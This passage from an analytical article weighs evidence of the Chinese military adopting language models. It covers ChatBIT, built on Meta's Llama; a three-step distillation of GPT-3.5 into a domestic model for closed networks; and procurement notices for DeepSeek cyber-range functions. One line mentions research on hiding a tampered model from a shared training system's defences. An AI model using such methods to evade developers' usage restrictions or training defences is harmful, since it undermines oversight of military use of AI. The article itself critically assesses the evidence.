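The main example is a March 2025 story about a deep-sea cable cutter that, according to the headline, "could reset the world order". The newspaper wrote that the device could cut cables 4,000 metres down and that China had officially disclosed it. But the engineers had tested it in a water tank, where it cut an armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. A tank test cannot show whether the seals would survive the pressure at 4,000 metres, which exceeds 400 atmospheres, so the depth was at best a design target.

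The Chinese government had not made an announcement. The engineers had published in *Mechanical Engineer*, a journal that charges its authors and promises a decision within five working days, and the paper had been in a subscription database for about a month. Bloomberg, CNN and two think tanks still picked up the story. A scholar at one of the think tanks, Australia's Lowy Institute, took the "very public unveiling" as a sign that China was sending a message.

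Wang also mistakenly described the device as having a tiny "fuel tank". The cutter is electric, and the Chinese phrase refers to the oil that fills its interior. More importantly, Wang did not dispute that the engineers had built a cutter that worked in the test tank. The newspaper exaggerated what a real device could do, whereas the military AI in the Baidu story was only a proposal.

Several of the other stories have similar faults. One said researchers had installed an Nvidia module in a hypersonic aircraft, but they had run a simplified engine model on a controller and warned that real use needed more research. Another mentioned the American F-22 fighter 21 times, although the paper never names it and the researchers ran all their tests on a computer. A third suggested that a giant whirlpool might have caught a US submarine, and said Beijing had "declassified" the research. The scientists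 had discussed their survey openly for years and finished it 11 days before the accident.

Wang chose the nine stories and did not count how many others the newspaper had published or how many of those were accurate. The review therefore shows a recurring fault but not how common it is. Wang could not find some of the F-22 story's figures in the paper, but conceded that a lack of radar expertise might be the reason.

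Neither the newspaper nor Chen appears to have replied. Specialists have taken different views of the newspaper's work. China in Space's *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?* endorsed Wang's criticism and called a story about China's space station the latest in a series of exaggerated reports. *The Humble Brag*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, took seriously a January 2025 story about a simulated American missile attack on a Chinese destroyer, treating the simulation as a hint of advanced electronic warfare capabilities while questioning the PLA's transparency and messaging.

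### ChatBIT

A paper is stronger evidence when its authors have adapted a model rather than just asked it questions. The best-known example is ChatBIT, described in 2024 by six Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They took Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets people download, and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogue records. They wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Pomfret and Pang reported on the work for Reuters that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta told them that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised, but it has few ways to enforce its ban on military use once someone has downloaded a model.

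*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A high score shows that a model writes like its reference texts, which is not enough for a commander to trust it. The authors also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong. A model trained on military dialogue should do better than a general one on such questions.

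Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than building one, and Meta had an interest in playing the project down. But Pineau reasonably questioned what the researchers had achieved. They did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and they described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later.

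Cheung, who studies Chinese technology at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found related work in the defence industry. Researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help choose jamming tactics in simulated air combat, and raised the program's score by about 25 to 31%. A team at the arms maker NORINCO studied how Llama 2 could direct simulated troops. This work resembles what Chen described in January 2024, but it didn't need a connection to a company's servers.

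### Getting a commercial model onto a closed network

Chen acknowledged in his story that military and civilian networks are separate. This makes a public chatbot nearly useless for real operations, because a commander would have to send battlefield data to the chatbot's maker. Sun's team avoided the problem by asking about old battles.

One way around the barrier is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a paper in which members of a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. They compared two models and reported no significant differences in the accuracy, completeness or concision of the summaries. The paper appeared in 2025 in *Command Control & Simulation*, the same journal as Sun's. It seems to be the work that Reuters attributed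 to PLA Unit 96941 in a July 2026 review of Chinese papers that used American models. Cheung suggests the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

In the case that Reuters described, the aim was a domestic model for use inside military networks. The process has three steps:

1. Researchers outside the closed network send samples of code to the commercial model and save the summaries it returns.
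2. They train a domestic model on the pairs of code and summary.
3. They move the trained model onto the closed network, where it can summarise secret code without contacting anyone.

The samples in the first step still reach an American company, so the researchers have to choose code they can safely reveal. The published results show that the training worked in a trial, but not that the unit now uses the model.

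Cheung's wider sample is dozens of academic and industry papers published between 2024 and 2026. Cheung concludes that researchers linked to the PLA distil Western models for military purposes and study ways to hide the distillation. Cheung doesn't explain how the papers were selected, and the notes for three of them are in the wrong order. Cheung cites a university paper as an attempt to conceal a model's origins, but its title and Cheung's own note describe hiding a tampered model from the defences of a shared training system. The code-summary case is more convincing because the paper's title matches Cheung's description.

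The simpler way around the barrier is to download an open-weight model, whose learned numerical values are public, and run it on the military's own computers. PLA buyers have asked for this. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 procurement notice for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu that would run on a military office network. In a May 2026 request for comments, the buyers wanted four families of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, to work entirely on an internal network without internet access.

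The military can also download a model and run it without the developer's knowledge or a dedicated line to the company. A denial of partnership like Baidu's could therefore be true even for a company whose model the PLA uses every day.

### What the PLA asks to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence of demand than papers, because a military body has to decide what it needs and offer to pay for it. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, combined such notices with PLA newspaper articles, academic papers, patents and contractors' own publicity. Many Chinese documents refer only to a "large model", which may not be a language model. Haver counted these only when other details confirmed that the model generated text or other content.

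Haver concluded that the PLA has designed intelligence tools based on generative AI and has probably bought some. The records contained three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking such tools for intelligence work, and fifteen more that Haver could not confirm. The clearest outcome was for a system that searches internet data for early signs of infectious disease. The buyer published the bidding results in December 2024. Haver also found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents by late May 2025, though some were repeats for the same document. Those documents did not show whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence.

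The patents are weaker evidence. Wang cites a 2022 Chinese government survey in which only 3.9% of invention patents from universities had reached industrial use, and military institutes may not do much better. In a September 2024 application, one institute of the Academy of Military Science listed Baidu's Ernie among the models for a system that summarises intelligence. The same list includes Gopher, a Google DeepMind model that was never open to the public, so the list can't be a record of what the institute had used.

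Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the largest collection of notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. Most of the projects they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

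In April 2026 two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, previewed a study focused on language models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They reported that PLA units had asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. One unit wanted DeepSeek for tasks including translation and flight path analysis, and another wanted it in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In early October the full study was not yet among the newest reports on CSET's website.

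McFaul and Bresnick wrote that their findings show the PLA "is deploying" these models. The notices they describe are requests, which do not prove that a supplier delivered anything or that it worked. McFaul and Bresnick were also arguing for tighter export controls, two days before a congressional committee was due to discuss the subject. Elsewhere in the article, though, they acknowledged that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

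According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private companies won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. The foundation found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months in 2025, on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day.

Buyers' interest continued into 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November that covered the notices that IANS described. One, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a range where personnel practise cyber operations and listed functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quoted the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice, so this may be a single project counted twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had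 used DeepSeek.

Military researchers disagree about DeepSeek's value. Researchers at an army academy warned that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, they also recommended V3 for small unmanned vehicles because it was more compact than DeepSeek's R1. The two models are the same size, since DeepSeek built R1 from V3. If the summary is accurate, the researchers made the kind of basic error that makes sceptics distrust such papers.

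### A scale of evidence

The table arranges the evidence by how close it comes to real military use.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Sun's situation awareness agent; most of the patents in Haver's study | Whether anyone built the system |
| Test of a public chatbot | Sun's exchanges with Ernie and Spark | Whether the answers were useful |
| Adapted model | ChatBIT; the code summariser attributed to Unit 96941 | Whether anyone used it outside the laboratory |
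| Purchase | Requests for DeepSeek, Qwen and iFlytek models; the disease-warning system | Whether the supplier delivered and the product worked |
| Fielded use | A contractor's reported sales to military universities; DeepSeek at an aircraft design institute | How often people use it, and how well it performs |

There is little evidence of fielded use. Haver cites the annual report of TRS, a Chinese software company that listed two military universities among the customers for its intelligence model, but TRS has an obvious reason to make its products sound successful. A senior figure at the AVIC institute that designs the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek. That account is first-hand, but it concerns aeronautical research at a manufacturer, not combat.

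The Sun paper belongs in the first two rows. Chen described it as a working military system, which would put it much higher. Pekingnology ranked it too low by denying any experiment on Ernie or Spark, since the researchers did question both chatbots.

A claim higher on the scale is not necessarily easier to check. Anyone who reads Chinese can compare Chen's story with Sun's paper. But CSET omitted references to individual notices from its February study because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and Recorded Future also keeps its procurement records private. Readers have to trust the researchers' selection and translation of these documents.

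The table is also a poor guide to timing, because Cheung estimates that Chinese papers appear one or two years after the work they describe. Sun's was quicker, appearing in December 2023, nine months after Baidu launched Ernie's chatbot. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its name appeared in military procurement documents the following month. A contractor called DataExa was already advertising a "military large model" in November 2023, before Sun's paper appeared, and its intelligence chatbot ran on a Chinese open model. Papers would not have given early warning of either development.

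Military demand is now better documented for iFlytek than for Baidu, the other company in Chen's story. PLA units have asked for iFlytek's models in procurement notices, while the later evidence on Baidu's Ernie is only a mention in a patent application.
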